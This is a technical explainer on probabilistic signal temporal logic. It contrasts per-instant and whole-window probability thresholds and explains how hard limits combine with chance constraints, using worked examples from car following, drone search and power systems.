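# Probabilistic signal temporal logic: requirements that combine hard limits with probability thresholds over rolling time windows

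## Signals, time windows and margins: the language being extended

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on real-valued quantities over bounded time intervals. A typical requirement is that a voltage stay under a limit, or that a drone reach its drop-off point within a minute and avoid buildings on the way. Engineers use STL to check recordings and simulations against such requirements, and to compute control actions that meet them. Probabilistic STL is a family of extensions that add probability thresholds, for systems whose sensors, forecasts or surroundings are too uncertain to guarantee that a requirement will be met.

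For example, a car follows another car, and its controller works in steps of 0.1 s. The commanded braking must never exceed 4 m/s². With probability at least 0.99, the separation between the cars must stay at or above 2 m throughout the next 10 s, which means at 100 instants, from 0.1 s to 10 s ahead. The braking limit is a hard clause with no probability attached, which is reasonable because the controller sets the braking command itself. The separation requirement has a probability threshold because separation also depends on the driver ahead, whose behavior over the next 10 s the controller can only predict.

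### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal is a function from time to values, such as the separation between two cars in metres. The true separation varies continuously, but the computer receives only a noisy sample every 0.1 s. Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, call it a fundamental problem to draw conclusions from the samples that also hold for the physical quantity. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives conditions under which this is possible. The main one is that the quantity cannot move further between two samples than the margin by which the samples pass. Suppose the gap between the cars can close at up to 10 m/s. Every moment between samples is within 0.05 s of the nearest one, so the true separation can dip at most 0.5 m below that sample. If all the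 samples read 2.5 m or more, the separation therefore stays at or above 2 m between them, which samples of 2.1 m would not guarantee.

The smallest statement in STL is a predicate, an inequality on the signal at one instant, usually in the form f(x) ≥ 0. For the separation d the predicate is d − 2 ≥ 0, and for the commanded braking u it is 4 − u ≥ 0. Larger formulas grow out of predicates by a short grammar, in which μ stands for any predicate and the vertical bars separate the permitted forms:

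φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ until[a, b] φ₂

The meaning of a formula at time t follows the same four forms:

- μ holds at t when its inequality is true of the signal at t.
- ¬φ ("not") holds when φ does not.
- φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ("and") holds when both parts do.
- φ₁ until[a, b] φ₂ holds when φ₂ is true at some instant t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ is true from t up to t′.

"Hazard lights on until[0 s, 60 s] stopped" thus requires the car to stop within a minute and keep its hazard lights on until it does. Authors differ on whether φ₁ must also hold at the end points t and t′. The difference is only one sample at each end, but it is worth checking when moving a formula between tools.

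The two most used operators are shorthand for special cases of "until". Eventually[a, b] φ means that φ holds at some instant of the window, and always[a, b] φ means that it holds at every instant. Many papers write F or ◇ for "eventually" and G or □ for "always". Without its probability, the separation requirement is written always[0.1 s, 10 s] (d ≥ 2).

Operators can be nested, which gives the language most of its expressive power. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, gives an example from circuit testing. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger switches on, the absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The second requirement is written "always (trigger rises → eventually[0, a] always[0, b] (|x| < 1))", with a = 600 and b = 300. The prose version leaves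 unclear whether the 300 units start at the trigger, at the deadline or when the signal settles. The nested formula specifies that they start when the signal settles.

### Margins

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how narrowly a signal satisfies a requirement. A separation that falls to 2.01 m and one that never drops below 40 m both satisfy the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of two signals that both meet the specification "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it so narrowly that a little bounded noise causes a violation.

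Robustness is a number that records this difference. It is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it, and its size measures by how much. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), compute it by the same recursion as the truth value. A predicate f(x) ≥ 0 has robustness f(x). "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" is an "and" over the instants of its window, so it takes the minimum over them, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "Until" takes the smaller of the robustness of φ₂ at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ₁ before t′ for each candidate instant t′, and then takes the largest of these values.

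Five samples of the separation, one second apart, are enough to see the rules at work.

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation d (m) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Robustness of d ≥ 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Robustness of d ≥ 2.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Robustness of always[0 s, 2 s] (d ≥ 2.5) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | – | – |

The formula always[0 s, 4 s] (d ≥ 2) has robustness 0.3, the smallest entry in its row, so the signal satisfies it with 30 cm to spare. The formula eventually[0 s, 2 s] always[0 s, 2 s] (d ≥ 2.5) requires the car to reach a separation of at least 2.5 m at some point in the next two seconds and then keep it for two seconds. The inner "always" gives the bottom row, where each entry is the minimum of three consecutive entries in the row above. The outer "eventually" takes the maximum of that row, 0.4, so the formula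 holds even though the separation is below 2.5 m at the one-second mark.

The 30 cm margin means that any other signal whose predicate values differ from these by less than 0.3 m at every instant gets the same verdict, a result that Donzé and Maler restate from Fainekos and Pappas. The computed number can underestimate the true distance to the nearest violating signal but never overestimates it. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) points out that when robustness is exactly zero, the sign alone does not settle satisfaction. For example, a separation of exactly 2 m satisfies d ≥ 2 and violates d > 2, but the robustness is zero for both requirements.

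Robustness also misses information, because minimum and maximum each keep the value at a single instant and discard the rest. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that all satisfy an "eventually" formula with the same robustness. One is positive for much of the window, another has only a brief spike, and the last comes so close to missing the deadline that a slight delay would violate the formula. They add a separate measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift before the verdict changes. More important for what follows, a margin doesn't measure how probable it is that the requirement holds. A margin of thirty centimetres is ample if the sensor is accurate to two centimetres, but means little if its typical error is half a metre.

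### How much signal a formula needs

The bottom row of the table has no entries after two seconds because the samples run out. Evaluating the nested formula at time zero requires 2 + 2 = 4 seconds of signal. In general, the required length is the largest sum of upper time bounds along any chain of nested operators. Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, apply this rule to a surveillance drone that must find each of three targets within 40 minutes after every moment in the first 30 minutes. The mission requires 30 + 40 = 70 minutes of signal because the last 40-minute window opens at minute 30. Maler and Ničković's trigger condition requires 900 time units of signal after each trigger, and the separation requirement requires 10 s.

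This sum is called the formula's length, or horizon, though strictly it is an upper bound on the horizon. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) defines the horizon as the smallest number of steps after which nothing in the signal can change the verdict, and for some formulas that number is lower than the sum.

As the car drives, the controller checks the same requirement at every step, over a window that has moved forward by 0.1 s. This is rolling evaluation, and it matches the way many controllers plan. They compute actions for the whole window, carry out the first, then compute again. Each moment after the first ten seconds of the drive falls inside 100 successive windows, moving from the far end of the first window to the next time step in the last.

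For a plain "always" requirement on a finished recording, this repetition adds nothing, because the overlapping windows merge into one long window and all of them pass exactly when the separation stayed at or above 2 m throughout. The repetition matters during the drive, when most of the window has not happened yet. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, note that a check on a partly observed run can be inconclusive, with the requirement neither satisfied nor violated so far. Tiger and Heintz handle a single window by rewriting the formula after each sample. If the separation was at least 2 m at the latest sample, "always for the next 10 s" becomes "always for the next 9.9 s", and if it was not, the whole formula becomes false at once. This catches violations promptly, but warning of a future violation requires a prediction.

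### When the position is only a distribution

So far, every formula has been evaluated on a signal whose values are known exactly. Tiger and Heintz use a drone near a no-fly zone to show what goes wrong when the values are uncertain. The point estimate of the drone's position lies outside the zone, and an STL formula evaluated on that estimate is true. When the position error is included, the drone has a 10 percent probability of being inside the zone, or 40 percent if the error is larger. The formula's truth value and margin are the same in both cases because neither depends on the error.

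If the predicate must hold for every position the drone might have, no position is safe under a Gaussian error, because the error has no upper limit. When the error does have a limit, planning for the worst case tends to be so cautious that Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, reject it as inapplicable. A common compromise is to pad the formula, requiring 2.7 m when 2 m is needed. This padding works for one level of uncertainty, but the level changes from minute to minute as satellites drop out of view or rain falls on a camera.

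A chance constraint puts the uncertainty into the condition itself. It requires that an inequality hold with at least a stated probability:

P(f(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the permitted failure probability, 0.01 for a threshold of 0.99. Suppose the predicted separation at some instant has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then P(d ≥ 2) ≥ 0.99 is equivalent to m ≥ 2 + 2.33σ, so the padding now scales with the uncertainty. If the mean is 3 m and the standard deviation is 0.3 m, the constraint holds because the required mean is 2.70 m. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m instead, the required mean is 3.16 m and the constraint fails, because the probability of keeping 2 m is only about 0.977.

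Sadigh and Kapoor build their predicates this way, but with the opposite sign convention. Each predicate contains a random parameter, such as the uncertain position of an obstacle boundary that a classifier has learned from sensor data. To evaluate the predicate, one computes the total probability of the parameter values that satisfy the inequality and compares it with 1 − ε. In a later version, *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, Sadigh and Kapoor observe that if the parameter is known exactly, this probability is either 0 or 1 and the predicate becomes an ordinary STL predicate.

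Yoo and Belta also considered keeping robustness and averaging it over the possible signals. They rejected this partly because the nested minima and maxima make the average hard to compute, and partly because a belief about where a target is already comes as a probability. Averages also call for caution in a safety requirement, because the average margin can be large even when one case in twenty ends in a collision.

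The probability depends on a model of the world at a given moment, so the verdict can change while both cars hold their course, because a new measurement has narrowed or widened the distribution. In Yoo and Belta's rolling scheme, a detection still in the future has a probability between 0 and 1, and once its moment has passed it counts as exactly 0 or 1. Donzé and Maler remark in a footnote that one behaviour either satisfies a formula or does not, and that a probability applies to a set of behaviours. A single finished drive therefore cannot satisfy "with probability 0.99", and whether it was smooth or included a close call, it can neither confirm nor refute the separation requirement. The evidence has to come from many drives, or from trust in the model that supplied the distribution.

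### Origins

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to generate programs that check continuous signals, such as simulation traces. They added numerical predicates to an existing logic of timed true-or-false events. Logics with probability thresholds are older. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), from the first half of the 1990s, describes Markov chains, systems that jump between discrete states with known probabilities. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) define its central operator as true at a state when runs from that state satisfy a temporal property with probability at least q. PCTL's basic statements are labels on states, though, and it has no inequalities on measured quantities. Later work came close to combining STL with probability thresholds. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking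 with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2010) tested whether a stochastic system meets a temporal property with more than a fixed probability, and *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) applied ordinary STL, with no probabilities in the formula, to stochastic models. The first versions of STL with a probability threshold written into the language appeared in October 2015, one by Sadigh and Kapoor and another by Yoo and Belta, who wrote that they knew of no earlier probabilistic form. Both pairs called their logic PrSTL, but Sadigh and Kapoor attach the probability to each predicate, while Yoo and Belta allow it around a whole temporal formula.

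## Where the probability goes: each instant or the whole window

There are two ways to write the separation requirement as a formula, and they differ only in whether the probability sits inside or outside "always":

always[0.1 s, 10 s] (P(d ≥ 2) ≥ 0.99)

P(always[0.1 s, 10 s] (d ≥ 2)) ≥ 0.99

With the probability inside, the formula has a per-instant threshold, so the probability of at least 2 m of separation must reach 0.99 at each of the 100 instants separately. With the probability outside, the formula has a whole-window threshold, so the 0.99 applies to the single event that the separation stays at or above 2 m at all 100 instants. The English sentence "with probability at least 0.99, the separation must stay at or above 2 m throughout the next 10 s" has the whole-window meaning, but several of the best-known logics can express only the per-instant one.

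### The definitions

In Sadigh and Kapoor's PrSTL, the threshold belongs to the predicate, which is true at time t when

P(λ(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − εₜ

Here ξ(t) is the state and control input at time t, λ is a function with a random parameter, and εₜ is the permitted failure probability, which may differ from one instant to the next. The temporal operators then work as in ordinary STL. Each probability is converted to true or false before a temporal operator applies, so the calculation does not use the dependence between instants.

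Two related logics share this structure. *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and colleagues) defines chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL). Its basic statement is Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − δ, where φ may combine several linear inequalities about the same instant. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) uses stochastic signal temporal logic (StSTL), whose basic statement is P(μ(v) ≤ 0) ≥ p. According to *pacSTL* (2025), which introduces another probabilistic version of STL, such languages typically attach the user's probability to the basic statements.

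Yoo and Belta's PrSTL has two kinds of formula. An event formula, such as "the drone eventually sees the target", has a probability. An instance formula is true or false for a given flight. The operator P≥λ[ψ] turns an event formula ψ into an instance formula, which is true when ψ has probability at least λ. PCTL, the older logic for Markov chains, also puts a temporal formula inside its probability operator, as Ohlmann and colleagues define it.

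*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a tool for checking running systems that uses the same operator. Its P≥p(φ) is true when the signals that satisfy φ have a total probability of at least p, and φ can be any temporal formula. The paper's opening example, P≥0.99[always[0, 10] (d ≥ dmin)], is almost the same as the separation requirement.

A logic's name and notation don't settle whether its probability threshold applies to each instant or to the whole window. Quansah and Bonnah credit their PrSTL to Sadigh and Kapoor, whose grammar has no probability operator that could enclose "always". In *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) require that the risk of a run violating φ not exceed δ. They define that risk from the predicates upward, and for "always" it is the largest risk at any single instant, even though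 the constraint looks like a limit on the whole formula.

They list value at risk as one of the risk measures. At level 0.01, the value at risk of the shortfall 2 − d is the smallest number v such that the shortfall is at most v with probability at least 0.99. It is zero or less exactly when P(d ≥ 2) ≥ 0.99. Requiring the largest value at risk over the window to be at most zero therefore gives the per-instant requirement again. Readers have to check how a paper defines "always" to know what it guarantees.

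### Why authors choose one or the other

Jha and colleagues keep probability out of the temporal operators because the timing in a mission, such as the order in which to visit positions, comes from the user and usually has no uncertainty. They also argue that perception gathers information about one instant, so its errors belong in the predicates for that instant. Li and colleagues argue that PCTL can express uncertainty about when an event occurs, while some applications only involve uncertainty about a signal's value at a given time. Limiting probability to the predicates also lets them translate a design problem directly into an optimization problem with chance constraints, which off-the-shelf software can solve.

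The argument about perception applies better to a map of fixed walls than to traffic. In one experiment, Jha and colleagues planned a path around walls and an obstacle whose positions were uncertain, with a permitted failure probability of 0.01. They drew 10,000 sets of positions and checked the entire path against each set. The path hit something in 8 cases, a rate of 0.0008, so the per-instant specification produced a plan that was also safe over its whole length. This is partly because their method of computing the path is cautious, and probably also because walls do not move during a run, so an error in a wall's position affects many instants together. In traffic, the driver ahead can do something new at any moment. Jha and colleagues note that prediction models add uncertainty about how the surroundings will evolve, beyond the uncertainty from perception errors.

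A per-instant threshold suits some requirements. Li and colleagues give the example of a room that should be at a comfortable temperature with more than 80 percent confidence at any time of day. Someone who enters at three o'clock cares about the temperature then. A whole-window threshold would instead require an 80 percent chance that the room stays comfortable all day, which would take a much more expensive heating system. If the room had an independent 0.8 probability of being comfortable at each of 24 hourly checks, only about one day in 200 would pass all of them.

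A monitor for drones near no-fly zones also treats each instant separately. In *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026) compute, five times a second, an upper limit on the probability that a drone is inside the zone or its safety margin. Temporal formulas then sort the sequence of risks into patterns. A risk above 25 percent at every sample of a short window counts as sustained, and two separate samples above 25 percent count as repeated. An operator learns more from these patterns than from a single number for the window. Yan and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the accuracy of the computed risks, not whether the drone enters the zone at some point on its trajectory.

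In search missions, the probability should apply to the whole formula. Yoo and Belta's drone has a noisy camera that often misses a target in plain view, but the mission succeeds if any one of many looks detects the target. The drone's controller therefore tries to maximize the chance of success over the whole flight.

### How large the gap is

Suppose the separation requirement holds with a per-instant threshold, and the probability of safe separation is exactly 0.99 at each of the 100 instants. The probability of a violation somewhere in the window is at most the sum of the 100 failure probabilities, 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the guaranteed probability of a safe window is 1 − 1 = 0.

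A simple case reaches this limit. If the separation drops below 2 m at exactly one randomly chosen instant in every window, each instant is safe with probability 0.99, but no window is safe throughout. If instead one window in 100 is unsafe throughout and the others are safe throughout, each instant and the whole window are safe with probability 0.99. No arrangement can do better, because a whole window cannot be more likely to be safe than any one of its instants. If the instants were independent, the whole window would be safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366.

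Which of these cases applies depends on how long violations last. A window contains 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad instant on average. If the windows with a violation contain m bad instants on average, then a fraction 1/m of all windows have a violation, and the probability of a safe window is 1 − 1/m.

| How violations occur | Average bad instants in a bad window (m) | Probability that the whole window is safe |
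|---|---|---|
| One isolated instant | 1 | 0 |
| Independently at each instant | 1.58 | 0.366 |
| For one second on average | 10 | 0.90 |
| For the whole window | 100 | 0.99 |

Independence is a poor model for two cars, because a separation of 1.8 m does not become 2.5 m a tenth of a second later. A violation lasting about a second is more plausible, and it leaves a 10 percent chance of a violation in the window, although the specifier may have expected 1 percent. The per-instant probabilities alone do not determine which row applies. A threshold of 0.9999 at each instant would guarantee 0.99 for the window in every case, but it is far stricter than necessary when violations last long. Methods for dividing the permitted failure probability more efficiently are called risk allocation.

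Even when a threshold covers a whole window, the guarantee over a longer period can be weaker. One of Quansah and Bonnah's driving specifications contains the formula always[0, 60] P≥0.99(always[0, 10] no collision). The outer "always" applies the 0.99 threshold separately to each ten-second window that starts within the next minute. Seven of these windows, placed end to end, cover the full 70 seconds. If all the probabilities come from the same forecast, the formula guarantees only that the chance of no collision over the 70 seconds is at least 0.93.

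### Operator by operator

A whole-window threshold is stricter than a per-instant one for "always", but not for every operator. In the table below, all thresholds are equal, and "whole-formula" means that the probability applies to the entire formula. The table omits negation because the logics define it differently.

| Operator | Per-instant version implies whole-formula version | Whole-formula version implies per-instant version |
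|---|---|---|
| and, always | no | yes |
| or, eventually | yes | no |
| until | no | no |
| always and eventually, nested in either order | no | no |

The upper two rows follow from basic probability. "A and B" is never more probable than A, so if the combination reaches the threshold, each part does too, but both parts can reach it when the combination does not. "A or B" is never less probable than A, so it reaches the threshold whenever one part does. "Until" contains both an "eventually" and an "always", so neither implication holds for it.

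A formula without negation still has a general lower bound on its probability. When a per-instant formula is true, some set of predicates at particular instants makes it true. If that set has n members, each with failure probability at most ε, the whole formula holds with probability at least 1 − nε. For example, eventually[0 s, 2 s] always[0 s, 2 s] (d ≥ 2.5), sampled once a second, needs d ≥ 2.5 at only three consecutive instants. If each has probability 0.99, the formula holds with probability at least 0.97. For "always" over 100 instants with the same probability at each, n is 100 and the formula gives a useless lower bound of 0.

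A per-instant threshold can also reject a good plan. Suppose a drone's camera detects a target with probability 0.7 on each of four independent looks. The target escapes all four with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the drone detects it at least once with probability above 0.99. But no single look reaches 0.99, so the per-instant "eventually" is false at that threshold.

"Or" causes the same problem at a single instant. Suppose a delivery robot holds a straight course toward a pedestrian who is about to step aside. By the time they meet, the pedestrian will be at least 1 m to the left with probability 0.5, at least 1 m to the right with probability 0.495, and in the way with probability 0.005, so the robot passes safely with probability 0.995. But if each side is a separate predicate with a threshold of 0.99, both predicates are false, and so is their "or". The robot then has to swerve or stop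 even though its course was safe enough.

A specifier can avoid this by putting the "or" inside the probability. In Sadigh and Kapoor's logic, a predicate can use any function, so one predicate can require the sideways distance to be at least 1 m in either direction. But their method for computing a controller relies on linear functions and Gaussian uncertainty, and this distance is not linear. C2TL allows the "or" directly, which Jha and colleagues use to describe obstacles. A vehicle is outside an obstacle with flat faces if it is beyond at least one face, so Jha and colleagues require Pr(beyond face 1 or beyond face 2 or …) ≥ 1 − δ.

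Some of the strictness comes back when Jha and colleagues translate this formula for the solver. The translation contains switches that select which face the vehicle must be beyond, and the solver sets them before anyone knows where the obstacle is. At least one selected face must then satisfy the threshold by itself. The translated constraint is therefore only a sufficient condition for the formula, although they call the step an equivalence. It can reject a plan that satisfies the formula, but it cannot accept one that violates it. In the pedestrian example, the C2TL formula would hold and the translated constraint would fail.

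### Multiplying probabilities

A whole-window threshold requires a probability for the whole formula, which is harder to compute than 100 separate ones. Yoo and Belta build it up from the probabilities at single instants. "And" multiplies the probabilities of its parts, "always" multiplies over the instants of its window, and "eventually" multiplies the failure probabilities and subtracts the result from one:

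Prob(always ψ) = ∏ Prob(ψ, t′)

Prob(eventually ψ) = 1 − ∏ (1 − Prob(ψ, t′))

These rules are correct when the parts are independent. The parts of a nested formula usually aren't independent, even if the instants are, because neighboring windows share instants. We can check this with an example from Yoo and Belta's own paper, the formula always[0, 1] eventually[0, 3] μ, where μ means that the drone detects the target. The detection probabilities at times 0 to 4 are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6.

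- The window that starts at time 0 contains a detection with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.988.
- The window that starts at time 1 contains a detection with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.976.
- The product is 0.964, the value in their table.

Both windows contain times 1, 2 and 3, so a detection at any of these times satisfies both. The probability of at least one such detection is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.94. Otherwise the drone must detect the target at both time 0 and time 4, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The exact value for independent instants is therefore 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.48 = 0.9688.

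That error is small, but it grows with the overlap. Yoo and Belta's surveillance mission, in steps of one minute, has 31 windows of 40 minutes, and the drone must find every target in each window. Adjacent windows share 40 of their 41 instants. Suppose that the drone detects a given target with probability 0.1 in each minute, independently. One window succeeds with probability 0.9867, so the product rule gives 0.9867³¹, or about 0.66, for all 31 windows. But the mission fails for this target only if there are 41 misses in a row. Such a run starts either at minute 0 or in one of the next 30 minutes, just after a detection, so its probability is 0.9⁴¹ × (1 + 30 × 0.1) = 0.053, and the correct probability of success is about 0.95.

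The rule underestimates the probability in both examples, but overestimates it when the operators are in the opposite order. For eventually[0, 1] always[0, 3] μ and the same five detection probabilities, the rule gives 0.273, while the exact value is 0.193.

The product rule also assumes that the instants are independent, and the error from this assumption can be more dangerous. Yoo and Belta assume that observations are independent once the target's true position is known. However, the detection probabilities for future instants average over all the positions the target might have, and a drone that searches the wrong valley will miss on every look. Suppose the target is in the search area with probability 0.9, and each look finds it with probability 0.8 if it is there. Each look succeeds with probability 0.72, so the product rule gives 1 − 0.28⁴ = 0.994 for four looks. The true probability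 is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2⁴) = 0.899. Yoo and Belta leave violations of their independence assumption to future work. They use the computed number mainly to rank candidate flight paths, where a bias that affects all paths alike may do little harm, but it does more harm if someone compares the number with a threshold of 0.99.

Other work on whole-formula probabilities avoids the multiplication. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* divides the permitted failure probability among the parts of the formula, which is safe for any kind of dependence. Quansah and Bonnah simulate many signals and count how many satisfy the formula, so the accuracy of their result depends on how well the simulation captures the dependence between instants. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) shrinks the region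 in which each predicate counts as true. If the planned trajectory satisfies the formula with these smaller regions, the real trajectory satisfies the original formula with probability at least 1 − δ. This result holds in continuous time, where adding up the failure probabilities of individual instants would not work because there are infinitely many of them. Safaoui and colleagues also tighten each predicate and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, but their definition of risk gives a guarantee for each instant rather than for the whole trajectory.

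### Holding 99 percent of the time

"The separation must be at least 2 m for 99 percent of the time" is a different requirement again, and involves no uncertainty about the signal. In a window of 100 instants, it allows the separation to fall below 2 m at one of them. Ordinary STL has no convenient way to write this, because "always" requires the condition to hold at every instant and "eventually" requires it at only one or more.

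*Signal Convolution Logic* (Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues, 2018) presents a logic for such requirements. Its operator ⟨k, p⟩φ is true when φ holds for at least a share p of the window, where the function k, called a kernel, sets how much each moment counts. A flat kernel counts all moments equally. The paper applies the logic to an artificial pancreas, a device that releases insulin automatically. One formula detects an unhealthy day, on which blood glucose is at or above 180 for at least three hours (12.5 percent of the day). Another requires glucose to stay at or above 70 for at least 95 percent of the day, so a brief measurement error does not count as a violation. A kernel that increases over time gives more weight to high glucose shortly before the next meal, when it is more dangerous.

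Robustness also applies to requirements that must hold for only a share of the window. It is roughly the largest margin that the signal keeps for that share. The five separation samples from earlier, 2.6, 2.3, 2.9, 3.4 and 3.1 m, violate always (d ≥ 2.5) by 0.2 m because of the 2.3 m sample. If only at least 80 percent of the samples must be 2.5 m or more, they satisfy the requirement with a margin of 0.1 m.

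Silvetti and colleagues say their operator quantifies over time, whereas the probabilistic logics PrSTL, StSTL and C2TL quantify over the values a signal might have. At one point they call the share of time a probability, and it is the probability that φ is true at a randomly chosen moment of one known signal. A single recording is therefore enough to decide a requirement on the share of time, but not one with a probability threshold.

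Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, define an operator that is true when a condition holds for a total of at least τ time units in a window, with or without interruptions. They use it to express a voltage limit from IEEE Standard 1547-2018, which covers solar panels, batteries and other small power sources on the electric grid. The voltage must never exceed 2.0 times its nominal peak, and in any one-minute window it may exceed 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 ms in total. Chen and colleagues state that STL cannot express such limits on total time. For sampled signals it can in principle, by listing every permitted combination of samples above 1.7 times the peak, but the list would be impractically long. At their step of 0.1 ms, a minute has 600,000 samples, and there are about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose which 16 of them are above that level.

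The three kinds of requirement can disagree about the same traffic, as some patterns of violation over many ten-second windows show.

| Pattern of violations | Lowest probability of d ≥ 2 at any instant | Probability that d ≥ 2 throughout the window | Windows with d ≥ 2 for 99 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad instant in every window, at a random time | 0.99 | 0 | all |
| One bad instant in every window, always 5 s from the start | 0 | 0 | all |
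| One window in 100 bad from beginning to end | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 in 100 |

If each instant is safe with probability at least 0.99, then the average share of safe time over many windows is also at least 0.99, although a particular window may be much worse. A driving log in which 99 percent of samples show a separation of at least 2 m is consistent with a probability of 0.99 at each instant, but also with a violation in every ten-second window.

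## Combining hard limits and probability thresholds in one formula

The full requirement for the following car joins a hard clause and a probability threshold with "and":

always[0 s, 10 s] (u ≤ 4) ∧ P(always[0.1 s, 10 s] (d ≥ 2)) ≥ 0.99

Quansah and Bonnah's grammar accepts this formula unchanged because clauses don't need a probability operator. PrSTL, StSTL and C2TL attach a probability to every predicate, so they can express the separation clause only in its per-instant form, and each needs some way to disable the probability for the braking limit.

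### Hard clauses in each logic

In PrSTL, a clause becomes hard when the random parameter in its predicate is known exactly, because the predicate is then an ordinary STL predicate. Sadigh and Kapoor combine hard and probabilistic clauses for a four-rotor drone that must fly under a ceiling. Its roll, pitch and thrust commands must never exceed 0.3 in magnitude. Because the drone learns the ceiling's position from sensor data as it flies, the requirement to stay below the ceiling is probabilistic and must hold with probability above 0.95 at each instant.

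StSTL writes the required probability p as a superscript on the predicate, and Li and colleagues omit it when the quantity is deterministic. They reason that such a predicate is true exactly when its inequality holds, whatever the value of p, although at p = 0 every predicate is true. In their main case study, a controller that distributes electric power on an aircraft must keep each battery at 30 percent charge or more with probability at least 0.95. It must also always disconnect a failed generator, which is a hard requirement on the switches.

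C2TL expresses a hard limit by setting the permitted failure probability δ to 0, which turns Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − δ into Pr(φ) ≥ 1. Unlike the other two methods, this one can be applied to an uncertain quantity, though there may be no controller that can meet the resulting clause. The method fails in PrSTL, whose predicates use a strict inequality, P(…) > 1 − ε. With ε = 0, the probability would have to exceed 1, so even a true statement about a known quantity would be false. Sadigh and Kapoor's definition of PrSTL allows ε = 0, but a hard clause in PrSTL needs a known quantity and an ε above 0.

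### When the noise has no upper limit

If the separation clause were also made hard, no mean separation would be large enough to satisfy it under a Gaussian prediction error. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the required mean rises from 2.70 m for a probability of 0.99 to 3.12 m for 0.9999 and 3.43 m for 0.999999, and no finite value gives a probability of 1. Jha and colleagues likewise conclude that no path rules out a collision with obstacles if the positions of their faces have Gaussian errors. The only exceptions are inequalities from which the noise drops out. For example, if the uncertainty about another car comes only from its speed, its position is certain at the moment of the last observation.

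One remedy is to place hard clauses only on quantities that the controller sets or knows. *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) does this by applying a probability threshold to the system's state at each step and hard limits to the commands. Those limits often reflect what the motors or valves can physically do.

Even a limit on commands can fail if the controller corrects its commands in response to noise. Suppose the planned braking is 3 m/s² and the controller adds 2 m/s² for every metre by which the separation falls short of the plan. A shortfall of more than 0.5 m pushes the command over the limit of 4 m/s². If the deviation from the plan is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, this happens about 5 percent of the time. Capping the command at 4 m/s² satisfies the hard clause, but the car then recovers its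 separation more slowly than planned, so the computed probability of meeting the separation clause is too high.

Karam and colleagues include the cutoff in the model. The correction that remains after the cutoff always lies between zero and the full correction, and they compute a limit on how far the state can stray that holds with the required probability for every case in that range. Their proof assumes a system that settles without control. The separation between two cars doesn't, so the result does not carry over directly to the example.

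A hard clause on a known quantity also depends on up-to-date information. In Li and colleagues' simulations of an aircraft with two controllers, a generator shuts down at time 34, but the slower controller, which plans the connections, does not detect this until time 40. Until then, its plan can satisfy the hard clause on outdated data while relying on a generator that is no longer running. The faster controller has to connect a replacement.

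Another remedy is to assume that the disturbance is bounded. *pacSTL* mentions several temporal logics that do this by evaluating formulas on sets of possible values. It notes that they either restrict predicates to linear inequalities or use interval approximations that can be very conservative. If the error in the predicted separation never exceeds 0.9 m, a predicted separation of 2.9 m satisfies the hard clause. But if 0.9 m is three standard deviations of a Gaussian error, the clause still fails with probability up to 0.00135 at each instant, which makes it a chance constraint with an unstated failure probability. Where neither remedy is justified, the clause needs an explicit threshold.

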